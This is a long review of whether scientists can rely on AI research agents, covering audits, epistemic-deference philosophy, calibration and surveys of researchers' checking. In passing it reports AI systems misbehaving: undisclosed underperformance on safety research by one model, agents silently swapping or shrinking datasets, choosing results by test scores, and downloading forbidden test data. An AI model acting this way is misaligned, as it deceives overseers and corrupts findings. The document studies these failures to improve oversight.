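These percentages come from 619 tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each record, although it was also one of the three models tested, along with GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b. All three are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

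Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way these agents work cannot justify their findings. The agents' results in this study were not reliably true either, so a defender of computational reliabilism could not excuse the poor reasoning by pointing to reliable results. On two of the hardest tasks, the chance that an agent would succeed every time fell below 5 percent within four to six attempts.

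A good record is also harder to extend to new cases when the reasoning behind it is poor. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes agents that tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two other models, the agent reached a result that looked right, but its reasoning failed when conditions changed. Reliability on one kind of task also doesn't guarantee reliability on another. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

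It is hard to say whether human scientists do better. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, by the philosopher Carole Lee (2026), reviews a 2015 project in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated published psychology studies and measured success in several ways. Of the repetitions, 36 percent gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The teams judged 39 percent successful. In 47 percent, the original effect fell within the new study's 95 percent confidence interval. When the project combined the old and new data, 68 percent of the effects were significant in the original direction.

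Kosmos's 79.4 percent is not comparable to any of these figures, because its graders could confirm a statement using existing data or publications, while the psychologists collected new data. A statement that correctly describes one dataset may not hold in another.

Reported numbers allow a somewhat closer comparison between human and AI papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found that 85 of 135 papers (63 percent) reported numbers that contradicted the evidence. But the judge could read the agents' files, whereas the psychology check could only compare the numbers in a paper with one another, so it may have missed other errors.

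### Automated error-finding tools

Careful audits are slow, so researchers are building software to do part of the work. Carole Lee mentions the Black Spatula project, which explores how well language models can find numerical, methodological and citation errors in papers. A tool called CORE-Agent tests whether a study's data and code reproduce its results.

Such tools work much better when they can read the logs and code as well as the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, studied two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. Both systems sometimes replaced or cut down the datasets they were supposed to use and did not disclose it. Both also favoured results with good scores on the final test data, which should not have influenced the choice. An automated auditor was right 53.7 percent of the time when it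 saw only the papers, little better than chance, and 81.5 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Peer reviewers often see little more than the paper, so their approval may be weak evidence that an AI-generated finding is correct. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* reports that one of three papers from The AI Scientist passed peer review at a workshop, but the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions.

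Queen and colleagues got better results from their own auditing tool. They altered 25 of 50 claims in a report and measured the tool's F1 score, which is close to 1 only if a tool flags most of the wrong claims and few of the right ones. The tool scored 0.965 when given the full record of the research and 0.268 when given only the report. Since the altered claims no longer matched the record, the test shows that the tool is good at finding misreported results, but not that it can tell whether an analysis was sound.

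Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a more cautious tool, which uses fixed rules to match each number in a paper with the run that produced it. Human labellers agreed with 78 of the 85 matches it certified. But it certified only 23 percent of the claims, and most of the others were traceable too. A match is therefore good evidence of where a number came from, but the lack of one is only a reason to look further.

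Overstated conclusions are harder to catch. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports that people who audited five AI-written papers found the numbers almost always right. The errors that remained were mostly claims about a wider class of methods or settings than the agents had tested. For example, the system's automated auditor approved a sentence about linear classifiers in general because it found support for a claim about logistic regression, which is one kind of linear classifier. This resembles Kosmos's weakness at interpretation. Five papers are too few to give an error rate.

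Carole Lee's main concern is that people will use these tools for purposes they do not suit. She discusses machine-learning models that predict whether a study will replicate, with an accuracy of 65 to 78 percent. The developers trained the models on the replication teams' own judgements, by which 39 percent of the psychology studies succeeded, but suggested that the models could improve confidence in findings. Lee argues that combining the original and replication evidence, which gave a figure of 68 percent, would suit that purpose better. Journals could make a similar mistake if they labelled a paper "verified" because a program had traced its numbers.

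### Errors that nobody can trace to a cause

Suppose the audit finds that the agent wrongly excluded 30 tumours. If a laboratory instrument had caused the error, a technician might find the faulty part, replace it and work out which earlier readings it had affected. This is rarely possible with a trained model, because nobody can identify the part of the network that made the bad choice. The biologist can put the 30 tumours back, but she can't tell what other mistakes the same fault has caused.

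Queen and colleagues had saved every stage of the work, so they could find the round in which the model downloaded the test data. They went back to the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. This repaired the research and closed one route to the data, but it did not change whatever in the model had led it to ignore the instruction.

Changing the software around a model may not help much either. In Ríos-García and colleagues' analysis, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, while the surrounding software, which people can read and edit, accounted for 1.5 percent.

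Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, explains that the problem is especially bad for generative models because their outputs, such as molecular structures or text, are complex. If a classifier misreads some X-rays, researchers can vary the brightness and may discover that it fails on dark images. But a generated molecular structure can be wrong in countless ways, and fixing one flaw may introduce another. Rathkopf is most worried about "corrosive hallucinations", which are errors that change what scientists conclude and that nobody knows how to anticipate.

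He answers that scientists can make a model reliable without tracing each error to its cause, as long as they can predict where errors are likely. AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein system, sometimes invents a structure for part of a protein that has no fixed shape. Its developers used chemistry to limit such errors, penalising the model during training when, for example, it placed atoms impossibly close together. AlphaFold 3 also gives each part of a structure a confidence score, and the high-scoring parts have agreed well with later experiments. Researchers can therefore use those parts and treat the rest with caution.

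Rathkopf's other example is GenCast, which forecasts the weather. It produces many forecasts from different random starting points, and how much they disagree closely matches the size of its errors. Forecasters can therefore see when to be careful, even if they don't know why a particular forecast went wrong.

The biologist's agent has no comparable safeguards. No theory of cancer is precise enough to rule out a wrong gene the way chemistry rules out overlapping atoms, and the agent's stated confidence means little until someone has checked it against the agent's error rate. The biologist could borrow GenCast's method and run the agent ten times. If it named a different gene each time, she would have a clear warning. Mitchener and colleagues say that separate runs of Kosmos may reach different discoveries. But if all ten runs named the same gene, she would have ruled out only the errors that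 vary from run to run, and the bad hospital records would affect every run.

Sharing information about errors might help. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research agent a tracking number, so that scientists could find out whether an agent tends to make a particular kind of mistake. They point out that agents keep changing with updates and further training, so it may be unclear whether an old record still applies.

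Rathkopf leaves open whether general-purpose models can become as reliable as AlphaFold or GenCast. He mentions one possibility, the Virtual Lab, in which several language models criticise one another's hypotheses and then use specialised tools to make predictions. Human experimenters still test those predictions in the laboratory.

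## Deciding how far to defer

The biologist can learn from tests and audits roughly how often her agent is right. She still has to decide how much its conclusion should change her own view, especially if she has reasons to disagree.

Suppose she asks the agent whether high activity in the gene helps cause resistance to the drug. In her field, about one in five hypotheses of this kind turn out to be true, so she starts with a probability of 0.2, called the prior. The agent endorses the hypothesis. On earlier questions with known answers, it endorsed 90 percent of the true hypotheses and 10 percent of the false ones.

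Out of 100 such hypotheses, 20 would be true, and the agent would endorse 18 of those. It would also endorse 8 of the 80 false ones. So 18 of its 26 endorsements would be correct, and an endorsement raises the probability that the gene contributes to resistance from 0.2 to 0.69. This is lower than the agent's overall accuracy of 0.9 because 72 of its 90 right answers would be rejections of false hypotheses.

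Someone who defers to the agent lets its judgment settle or strongly shape her belief. Philosophers disagree about what else she should consider. The preemption view holds that an authority's judgment should replace her own reasons, while the total-evidence view holds that it is strong evidence she should weigh with everything else she knows.

### The track-record argument

Joseph Raz developed preemption as part of a theory of political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) says we are justified in treating someone as an authority if we conscientiously judge that we are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out ourselves. Her example of preemption is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may also be in a hurry or worried about a fine, but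 those reasons don't affect the decision.

Zagzebski thinks even a GPS system can be authoritative in this sense, although authority between people also involves trust. So her view could extend to an AI agent.

The main argument for preemption comes from Raz. Suppose someone knows that she makes more mistakes than an authority does on certain questions. If she makes up her own mind about each question and gives the authority's answer some extra weight when it disagrees with hers, she will change her mind in some cases but not others. She will make mistakes at the authority's rate where she ends up agreeing with it, and at her own, higher rate where she still contradicts it. If she has no other relevant information, she can match the authority's accuracy only by letting its judgment replace hers every time.

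Suppose the biologist's own judgment is right 70 percent of the time, the agent's is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree about 34 of the 100 hypotheses, and the agent would be right about 27 of those. If she followed her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements, she would be right about 80 hypotheses, compared with 90 if she always followed the agent.

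Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to choose green only 75 percent of the time. If they chose at random in that proportion, they would be right about 62 percent of the time.

### Objections to preemption

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that Raz's argument shows at most that we should always follow an authority, not that we should set our own reasons aside. The biologist would do just as well if she treated the agent's verdict as evidence strong enough to always outweigh her own reasons. She could do better by overruling the agent only when she has good reason to think it is wrong. If she caught five of its ten mistakes and wrongly overruled it twice, she would judge 93 hypotheses correctly.

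Raz assumed that the person has no other relevant information, but a working scientist usually has some. Even a less reliable judgment can be informative if it rests on different evidence. In about 11 of the 34 disagreements, the agent endorses a hypothesis that the biologist would reject, and about five of those 11 hypotheses are true. So if her own knowledge of tumours had led her to reject the hypothesis about the gene, the probability that it is true would be 0.49 instead of 0.69.

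Evidence from outside the agent's analysis can make a larger difference. Suppose a colleague tells her about an unpublished experiment in which switching the gene off did not make resistant cells respond. She thinks this result is five times as likely if the gene plays no part in resistance as if it does. The agent's endorsement had left the odds at 18 to 8, or 2.25 to 1, in favour of the hypothesis. Dividing by five gives 0.45 to 1, or a probability of 0.31. Under strict preemption she would ignore the experiment and stay at 0.69, and it is hard to see how that would improve her record.

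Another objection is that preemption seems to require a patient to believe a trusted doctor who tells them to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can recognise the advice as outrageous only by comparing it with everything else they know, which is what the total-evidence view recommends.

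In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) stresses that authorities do not know everything. In one example, the philosopher Józef Bocheński, then a trainee pilot, carefully planned a flight that passed one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, but nothing in the story suggests that the instructor had considered the trainee's reasons.

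Jäger also points out that good teachers want pupils to see where their reasoning goes wrong, rather than replace their reasons with the teacher's opinion. A biologist who simply adopts the agent's verdict may end up with a true belief but no better understanding of resistance.

The philosopher Arnon Keren suggested that one could also suspend judgment in some of the cases where one disagrees with the authority. This gives up some true beliefs but avoids some false ones. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, so we should follow it when it does. This reply works only if the authority recognises when the evidence is inconclusive, and research agents often fail to recognise when they should stop.

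Lackey proposes instead that we treat experts as advisers. Jurors, for example, hear experts from both sides and then weigh all the evidence. An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on what a competent colleague briefly told her. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is true, but Lackey thinks she should not flatly assert it, because she can't explain the test results. The biologist would be in a similar position if she announced the finding relying only on the agent's report, however likely the finding was to be true.

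### The preemptionist's best reply

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower version of preemption. On his view, an expert's judgment replaces only our reasons within the expert's field, except those we have reason to think the expert has missed. The colleague's unpublished experiment would therefore still count, and the biologist could move to 0.31.

He argues that using the other reasons would count the same evidence twice. Suppose the biologist remembers a published study whose result is three times as likely if the gene contributes to resistance as if it doesn't. If she adds that result to the agent's endorsement, the probability rises from 0.69 to 0.87. But if the agent endorsed the hypothesis partly because of that study, its endorsement already reflects the result.

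Grundmann compares this with seeing objects that look red and then learning that they are under a red light. Their appearance is no longer evidence of their colour, however vivid it is. He thinks that learning that a better judge has already weighed our evidence similarly removes our reason to weigh it again.

He also rejects Zagzebski's reply about the pills. If an expert's judgment has replaced certain reasons, we can't use those reasons to dismiss the expert. We need other grounds, such as a logical mistake or disagreement among experts. He adds that true claims can sound outrageous. For example, if we lengthened a rope around the equator by 12 metres, it could stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, although most people would guess that the gap would be tiny. This is a useful warning against rejecting an AI-generated result because it is surprising.

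Grundmann's reply is convincing when the expert has weighed the evidence properly, but it depends on the assumption that experts respond rationally to the evidence they have. AI agents may not, since those that Ríos-García and colleagues studied often ignored evidence they had gathered. The biologist can often tell from the agent's logs whether it opened a particular study, which would be harder to establish with a human expert. She may not be able to tell from them whether the study affected the agent's answer.

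### Lange's total-evidence view of AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, because they are more reliable than their users in a particular area. But he argues that preemption would be a worse policy with AI than with people.

A system's success can make it seem infallible, so users may assume it has already considered their reasons when it has not. AI systems can also shape what people read and believe without their noticing, and the systems show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that might make people suspicious of a human expert. A doctor who sets aside her own reasons to accept an AI's unexplained diagnosis also gets no new reasons to replace them.

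The last point applies more clearly to an image classifier than to the biologist's agent, which gives her code and explanations she can examine, though the explanations are not always accurate.

Lange proposes that users treat an AI system's output as a contributory reason, which adds to their other reasons and does not replace them. They should defer to a system that has proved more reliable than they are, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

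- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last of these is close to Grundmann's exception, so he and Lange would both let the biologist use her colleague's experiment. They differ over evidence the agent has already considered. Grundmann would have her set it aside, while Lange would let her keep weighing it. Grundmann's policy seems better if the agent handles evidence well, and Lange's if it does not.

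Lange claims three advantages for his view. Experts who keep using their own judgment are less likely to lose their skills. The view also gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values, since somebody has to notice when not to follow the system. And it explains why people can reasonably distrust an AI system that has not been shown to be reliable.

The argument about skills is different from the other two. Keeping in practice may help the biologist catch errors next year, but it doesn't make her belief about this gene more accurate. She might even lose some accuracy now by questioning an agent that is usually right.

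Following this view also takes a lot of effort. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, because an authority needs sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to detect problems. Developers might have to design more interpretable systems and keep their data up to date, which some will consider unrealistic under commercial pressure. He thinks the effort is justified when the stakes are high, and that some narrow medical-imaging systems come close to meeting the standard. Users have to make an effort too. If the biologist looked for all four kinds of trouble behind each of the agent's 400 claims, she might save little time by using it.

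### Second opinions and long shots

Lange's conditions cover when a user should reconsider, but not how far she should change her mind. The calculation that gave 0.69 can help her decide how far.

An endorsement from a system with these error rates multiplies the odds by nine, because the system is nine times as likely to endorse a true hypothesis as a false one. If a second system with the same error rates agrees, and its mistakes are independent of the agent's, the odds rise from 2.25 to 20.25, a probability of 0.95. If the second system is a copy that always gives the same answer as the agent, the probability stays at 0.69.

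Many real systems will fall in between. Suppose the second system endorses 90 percent of the true hypotheses that the agent endorses, but also half of the false ones. Its agreement then raises the probability that a hypothesis is true only to 0.80.

If the independent system rejects the hypothesis, the two verdicts cancel out and the biologist is back at 0.2. Lackey points out that preemption gives little guidance here, since two conflicting authorities can't both replace her reasons.

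The prior matters as much as the error rates. A prior of 0.2 might suit a gene that researchers already suspected, but if the agent had picked the gene from thousands of candidates, 0.02 might be more realistic. Of 1,000 such hypotheses, 20 would be true, and the agent would endorse 18 of those along with 98 of the 980 false ones. A hypothesis it endorsed would then have only a 0.16 probability of being true.

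The error rates are estimates too. If the agent actually endorses 20 percent of false hypotheses, the original 0.69 falls to 0.53. The biologist should try a range of plausible rates and see whether her decision changes.

### When is a result probable enough to use?

How probable a result must be before someone relies on it depends on what they want to do with it. Let L be the loss from relying on the result if it is false, and G the gain from relying on it if it is true, both compared with not relying on it. If the result has probability p of being true, the expected gain is pG and the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Relying on it is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p > L/(L + G).

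Suppose the biologist is deciding whether to study the gene in her next experiment. Starting now wastes four weeks if the agent is wrong and saves her twelve if it is right. The threshold is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25, so 0.69 is easily enough.

A doctor might instead want to use the result to move patients to another drug. If the gene does not cause resistance, some of them would lose a treatment that works. If that harm is 50 times as large as the benefit of switching when the agent is right, the threshold is 50/51, or about 0.98, so a probability of 0.69 is far too low.

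| What the person deciding knows | Probability | Enough for the experiment (0.25)? | Enough for the treatment (0.98)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One endorsement, prior of 0.2 | 0.69 | Yes | No |
| Two independent endorsements | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| One endorsement and a copy's agreement | 0.69 | Yes | No |
| One endorsement and the colleague's contrary result | 0.31 | Yes, narrowly | No |
| One endorsement, prior of 0.02 | 0.16 | No | No |

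The losses and gains are rough judgments, and people may disagree about them, particularly when patients bear the loss and researchers get the gain. Writing the numbers down at least lets people see where they disagree.

### Measuring calibration

Some agents state how confident they are in each claim. The biologist could use those figures directly if they were well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matched the actual share of correct results.

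To measure calibration, researchers collect many claims with stated probabilities, find out which are true, and group them by confidence. Suppose an agent made 100 claims at 90 percent confidence and 100 at 60 percent. If 75 of the first group and 55 of the second were true, the gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points. The average gap, here 10 points, is called the expected calibration error. Estimates from small groups are unreliable. With only 30 claims at 90 percent, it would be unsurprising for a perfectly calibrated agent to get anywhere from 24 to 30 right.

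Good calibration is not enough to make a system useful. A program that gave every hypothesis in the biologist's field a probability of 20 percent would be perfectly calibrated, because one in five is true, but it would not help her choose between them. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the probabilities separate true hypotheses from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. The program would score 0.16, while the biologist would score about 0.075 if she used the agent's verdicts and updated her prior correctly each time.

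Calibration can also fail to carry over to new questions. An agent might learn to attach 69 percent confidence to its endorsements in a field where one hypothesis in five is true. If it used the same figure in a field where only one in fifty is true, just 16 percent of its endorsements would be correct.

Confidence expressed in words is even weaker evidence. One reader may take "likely" to mean 60 percent and another 90 percent, which makes the word hard to compare with a record of results. A language model can also write confidently whether or not its analysis went well. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research showing that people may treat fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when it does not reflect accuracy.

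Replacing "very likely" with "90 percent" helps only if somebody has compared such figures with outcomes. The biologist can also ask the agent whether it is sure. If it changes its confidence without new evidence or analysis, she has a reason to disregard both answers.

### Other proposals for warranted reliance

Karnatak and colleagues think accuracy and calibration are necessary but not enough for a particular user to be justified in relying on a particular output from a generative AI system. They propose three conditions, all of which the system must meet.

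An AI system should show epistemic humility. It should make its limits clear, say what users should do about them, and keep doing so when users ask for confirmation or challenge the answer. It should also provide epistemic access, which means that users can trace a claim to its evidence, see why the system chose that evidence, and contest the result. A list of citations is not enough if users can't tell whether the sources support the claim.

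The third condition is resistance to epistemic injustice, meaning the system should not dismiss the knowledge or experience of users and the people affected. Suppose a nurse tells the biologist's agent that the hospital wrongly recorded some patients as non-responders. If the agent disregarded this because it came from a nurse, it would fail the condition and also miss a serious fault in the data.

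These are sensible aims for designers, but justified reliance may not require all three. A program that only answered yes or no would give the biologist almost no access to its reasons, but she could still reasonably use it to choose an experiment if careful tests had established its error rates. Karnatak and colleagues might accept this, since they designed the framework for high-stakes work and say it applies less well to low-stakes uses. They also leave open how to measure whether a system meets each condition.

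Karnatak and colleagues describe two proposals that set different conditions for reliance. Tanchuk and Taylor (2025) divide responsibility among individuals, tools and institutions, while Marchal and colleagues (2026) also consider governance and where information came from. Both proposals fit the biologist's situation in one respect, because she depends on other people to test the agent.

Scholars also disagree about whether anyone can be obliged to defer. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties we might still have towards better-informed people if we reject preemption. Ferrario and colleagues deny that an AI system's high accuracy obliges people to rely on it. Majszak and Sartori defend the comparison between AI and human experts against an objection by Boisseau (2026), but say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, not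 that it is an expert.

An obligation to act on accurate predictions would be hard to defend, because the biologist and the doctor can agree that the probability is 0.69 and still be right to make different decisions.

### A procedure for a single result

A researcher can apply these ideas without settling the philosophical dispute:

1. Write down the exact claim and its prior before reading the AI system's answer. If possible, base the prior on how often similar claims have turned out to be true.
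2. Check that people have tested the system on this kind of question. If they have not, treat its answer as a suggestion to investigate.
3. Update the prior using the rates at which the system endorses true and false claims. Ignore confident wording, and use stated probabilities only if someone has checked their calibration on similar questions.
4. Give another system's agreement extra weight only to the extent that its mistakes are independent.
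5. Add any evidence the first system did not have. If it did have the evidence, check that it used it properly before deciding whether to count it again.
6. Estimate L and G for the decision at hand, and compare the probability with L/(L + G). Repeat this with less favourable error rates.
7. If the result falls short, look for the cheapest check that could change the decision. If no affordable check could do so, don't rely on the result for that purpose.

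## How researchers rely on AI in practice

Working out a prior and an error rate takes effort, and researchers often use quicker ways to judge an AI system's answer. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they used AI tools to explore a topic, sort papers into themes and develop research questions. Most were doctoral students, in fields from astrophysics to labour history. They used a language-model tool of their choice, then Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation links, and Elicit, which summarises them.

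All 15 judged credibility partly by social cues. They were more willing to trust a paper if they knew the author's earlier work. If they didn't, they looked at its methods, citation count and relevance, and at where it was published. These are reasonable ways to choose what to read, but they are little help in judging whether the AI tool summarised the paper correctly, because a tool can misreport a leading expert's work as easily as a beginner's.

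When these cues were not enough, eight of the 15 participants checked by hand, looking up names, publication years and citations, often more than once. One participant described a chatbot that cited real papers with no connection to the research, a problem that confirming a source exists can miss.

Seven participants noticed that the tools sounded confident whether or not a clear answer existed, and ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks such as getting an overview of a field. The participants may have been more careful than usual because someone was watching. They also worked on topics close to their own subjects, where they could recognise the important authors, and a researcher entering a new field would have fewer such cues.

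### How scientists check code and images

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code, nearly all of them in the United States. Each account described one recent task and how the researcher decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. The table shows the checks reported in the 506 accounts that were clear enough to classify, some of which mentioned more than one check.

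| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |
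| Did the calculation by hand | 1.2% |
| Tried another AI tool | 0.4% |

Code can run without an error message and still do the wrong calculation. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes this as a major source of error in AI-written research code. If the biologist's agent had swapped the labels for patients who responded and patients who did not, its program would still have run. One respondent guarded against such mistakes by making two small data files with obvious answers and running the code on them. Another admitted that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it".

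O'Brien and colleagues do not conclude that researchers check too little. Looking at a chart is enough to check it if you only asked the AI to change its colours, and respondents may have left some checks out of their short accounts. Most respondents were using chatbots, not agents that write and run code on their own.

More worryingly, respondents' confidence in their ability to evaluate the output was almost unrelated to the number of checks they reported (a correlation of 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). Respondents with less than about four years of programming experience tended to have more confidence in the tool than in themselves. So a colleague's certainty that the code is right may reflect her trust in the tool more than what she checked.

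Scientists can find it difficult to check an AI agent's work. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists who used Anthropic's Claude Science to analyse their own images of tissue. All ten inspected images to assess the agent's work, but eight had trouble following what it was doing as it ran. None of the agent's 75 visualisations was interactive, so four biologists opened their data in a separate image viewer. One of them got a working view only 24 minutes after the first attempt failed.

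### Time saved and time spent checking

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), which surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, reports that scientists save an average of nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time into more research. The average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

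Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its outputs. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) quotes Codreanu as saying that 89 percent of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

AI has also moved the bottleneck in research. About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. An agent might suggest ten genes to the biologist in an afternoon, but her laboratory would still need weeks to test each one, so she might be tempted to treat the suggestions as findings.

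These are the scientists' own estimates, and most of the researchers who collected them work for Google or Google DeepMind. The survey used online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, which is encouraging. But scientists can ask for a revision without checking the answer, and the messages can't show what they checked elsewhere. The team also surveyed 251 of the scientists, and Xu Yue (2026) reports in *China Science Daily* that about 45 percent of them said having to check or correct answers limited the value of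 AI.

### Why people rely on AI too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, has the strongest experimental support of the explanations researchers have proposed. O'Brien and colleagues note that studies have documented over-reliance on decision aids in many fields, and that people rely on an AI system more when its answers are harder to check.

Hugie and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate in view. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when those estimates matched their own initial errors. People may therefore be most persuaded by an AI system's agreement when they and the system are making the same mistake.

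A related explanation is that people take fluent, confident text as a sign of competence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people relied on a witness's confidence even when the testimony contradicted itself. Researchers could plausibly react to AI text in the same way. But some participants in the think-aloud study were well aware of the confident tone, so it does not always mislead people.

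Many models now display reasoning steps before they answer, although these steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues argue that users may mistake this display for understanding and so defer to the model. The experiments they cite support the narrower claim that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random. Lack and colleagues accept that displayed reasoning does not necessarily make people defer more, so their main claim remains unproven.

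They also want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, which seems to go too far. If the agent's stated reason for excluding 30 tumours is that their samples were damaged, the biologist can check the samples, whether or not that reason describes what happened inside the model.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) introduced the idea of "illusions of understanding" in AI-assisted science, arguing that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand the world better than they do. These scientists may also think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can help test, or think that an AI system has no point of view. Codreanu and colleagues list this among several worries debated with little empirical evidence. The survey of programmers is consistent with this idea, since respondents' confidence did not track their checking,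 but it did not test what they understood. A direct test would ask researchers how well they understood an AI-generated analysis and then have them explain it.

People who stop doing an analysis themselves may also lose the skill they need to check one. O'Brien and colleagues discuss a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), which found that people with more confidence in generative AI evaluated its output less critically. That is a reason for concern, but a single survey cannot show that anyone's skills have declined. The think-aloud study cannot show this either, because many of its participants had learned to do research before AI tools were common.

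People can also rely on AI too little. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes research in which people who overestimated their own skill relied too little on AI advice. Hugie and colleagues summarise a study of three radiology departments, in which the radiologists in only one department investigated the AI's recommendations and used them. Those in the other two did not use the AI's input in their final decisions. Investigating took a lot of effort, and the radiologists were already busy. Ignoring the system may have made their decisions somewhat less accurate, depending on how often it was right.

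### Which interventions help?

One promising way to reduce over-reliance is to have people think about a question before they see the AI's answer. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), cited by both O'Brien and colleagues and Hugie and colleagues, designs that did this reduced over-reliance but required more effort, and participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. A laboratory that chooses software by staff preference might therefore reject the version that reduces over-reliance most.

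Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's only partly protects a researcher from the AI's errors. The pathologists in Rosbach's study made their own estimates first and still gave extra weight to AI errors that resembled their own. A prior judgment helps a researcher notice when she and the AI disagree, but not when both are wrong in the same direction.

Explanations have had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that they made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not these were correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking is worth the effort. These findings are compatible because an explanation that points a biologist to the rows of data behind a number makes the number easier to check, while a paragraph of plausible reasoning may only make it more convincing.

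Showing uncertainty helps only if it points people to the errors. O'Brien and colleagues report that cues marking likely errors can direct programmers' attention to them. But in one study, highlighting parts of the code by the probability the model had given them did not change what programmers did. Even a useful confidence score can miss errors. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites an analysis of 74 structures from one family of receptor proteins, in which AlphaFold 3 got the overall shape right but often misplaced the molecule that binds to the receptor. It also cites work showing that high-confidence predictions can contain errors.

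Making people more suspicious of AI is not enough to help them judge which of its claims are correct. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an exercise that was meant to expose a model's weaknesses but made people rely on it less overall. Suppose an agent makes 80 correct claims and 20 wrong ones, and a warning leads a reviewer to reject 20 more of the correct claims and five more of the wrong ones. The reviewer is now 25 percentage points more likely to reject either kind and no better at telling them apart.

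Most of these experiments tested decision aids or programming tools, not research agents, so the effects may differ when the AI's output is a report with 400 claims.

### Signs that checking has become nominal

Checking is nominal when somebody still approves each result but would probably have approved it even if it had been wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that almost every system it reviewed keeps a point at which a person has to approve the work. A team can look for several signs that this approval no longer means much:

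- **The reviewer almost never rejects anything.** If about one in ten of an agent's claims is wrong and the reviewer has just approved 50 in a row, the chance that all 50 were right is only about 0.5 percent.
- **Reports get longer, but reviews do not.** The reviewer may be reading the summary and skipping the code.
- **Nobody can say what the check was.** "It looked right" and "it ran" do not explain what would have led the reviewer to reject the result.
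- **All the evidence comes from the AI.** The agent may have written its own tests, or another copy of the model may have reviewed its work. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) calls replication by systems with the same architecture "an echo".
- **Reviewers see only the finished paper.** Luo and colleagues' automated auditor did little better than chance without the logs and code, and a person may have the same difficulty.
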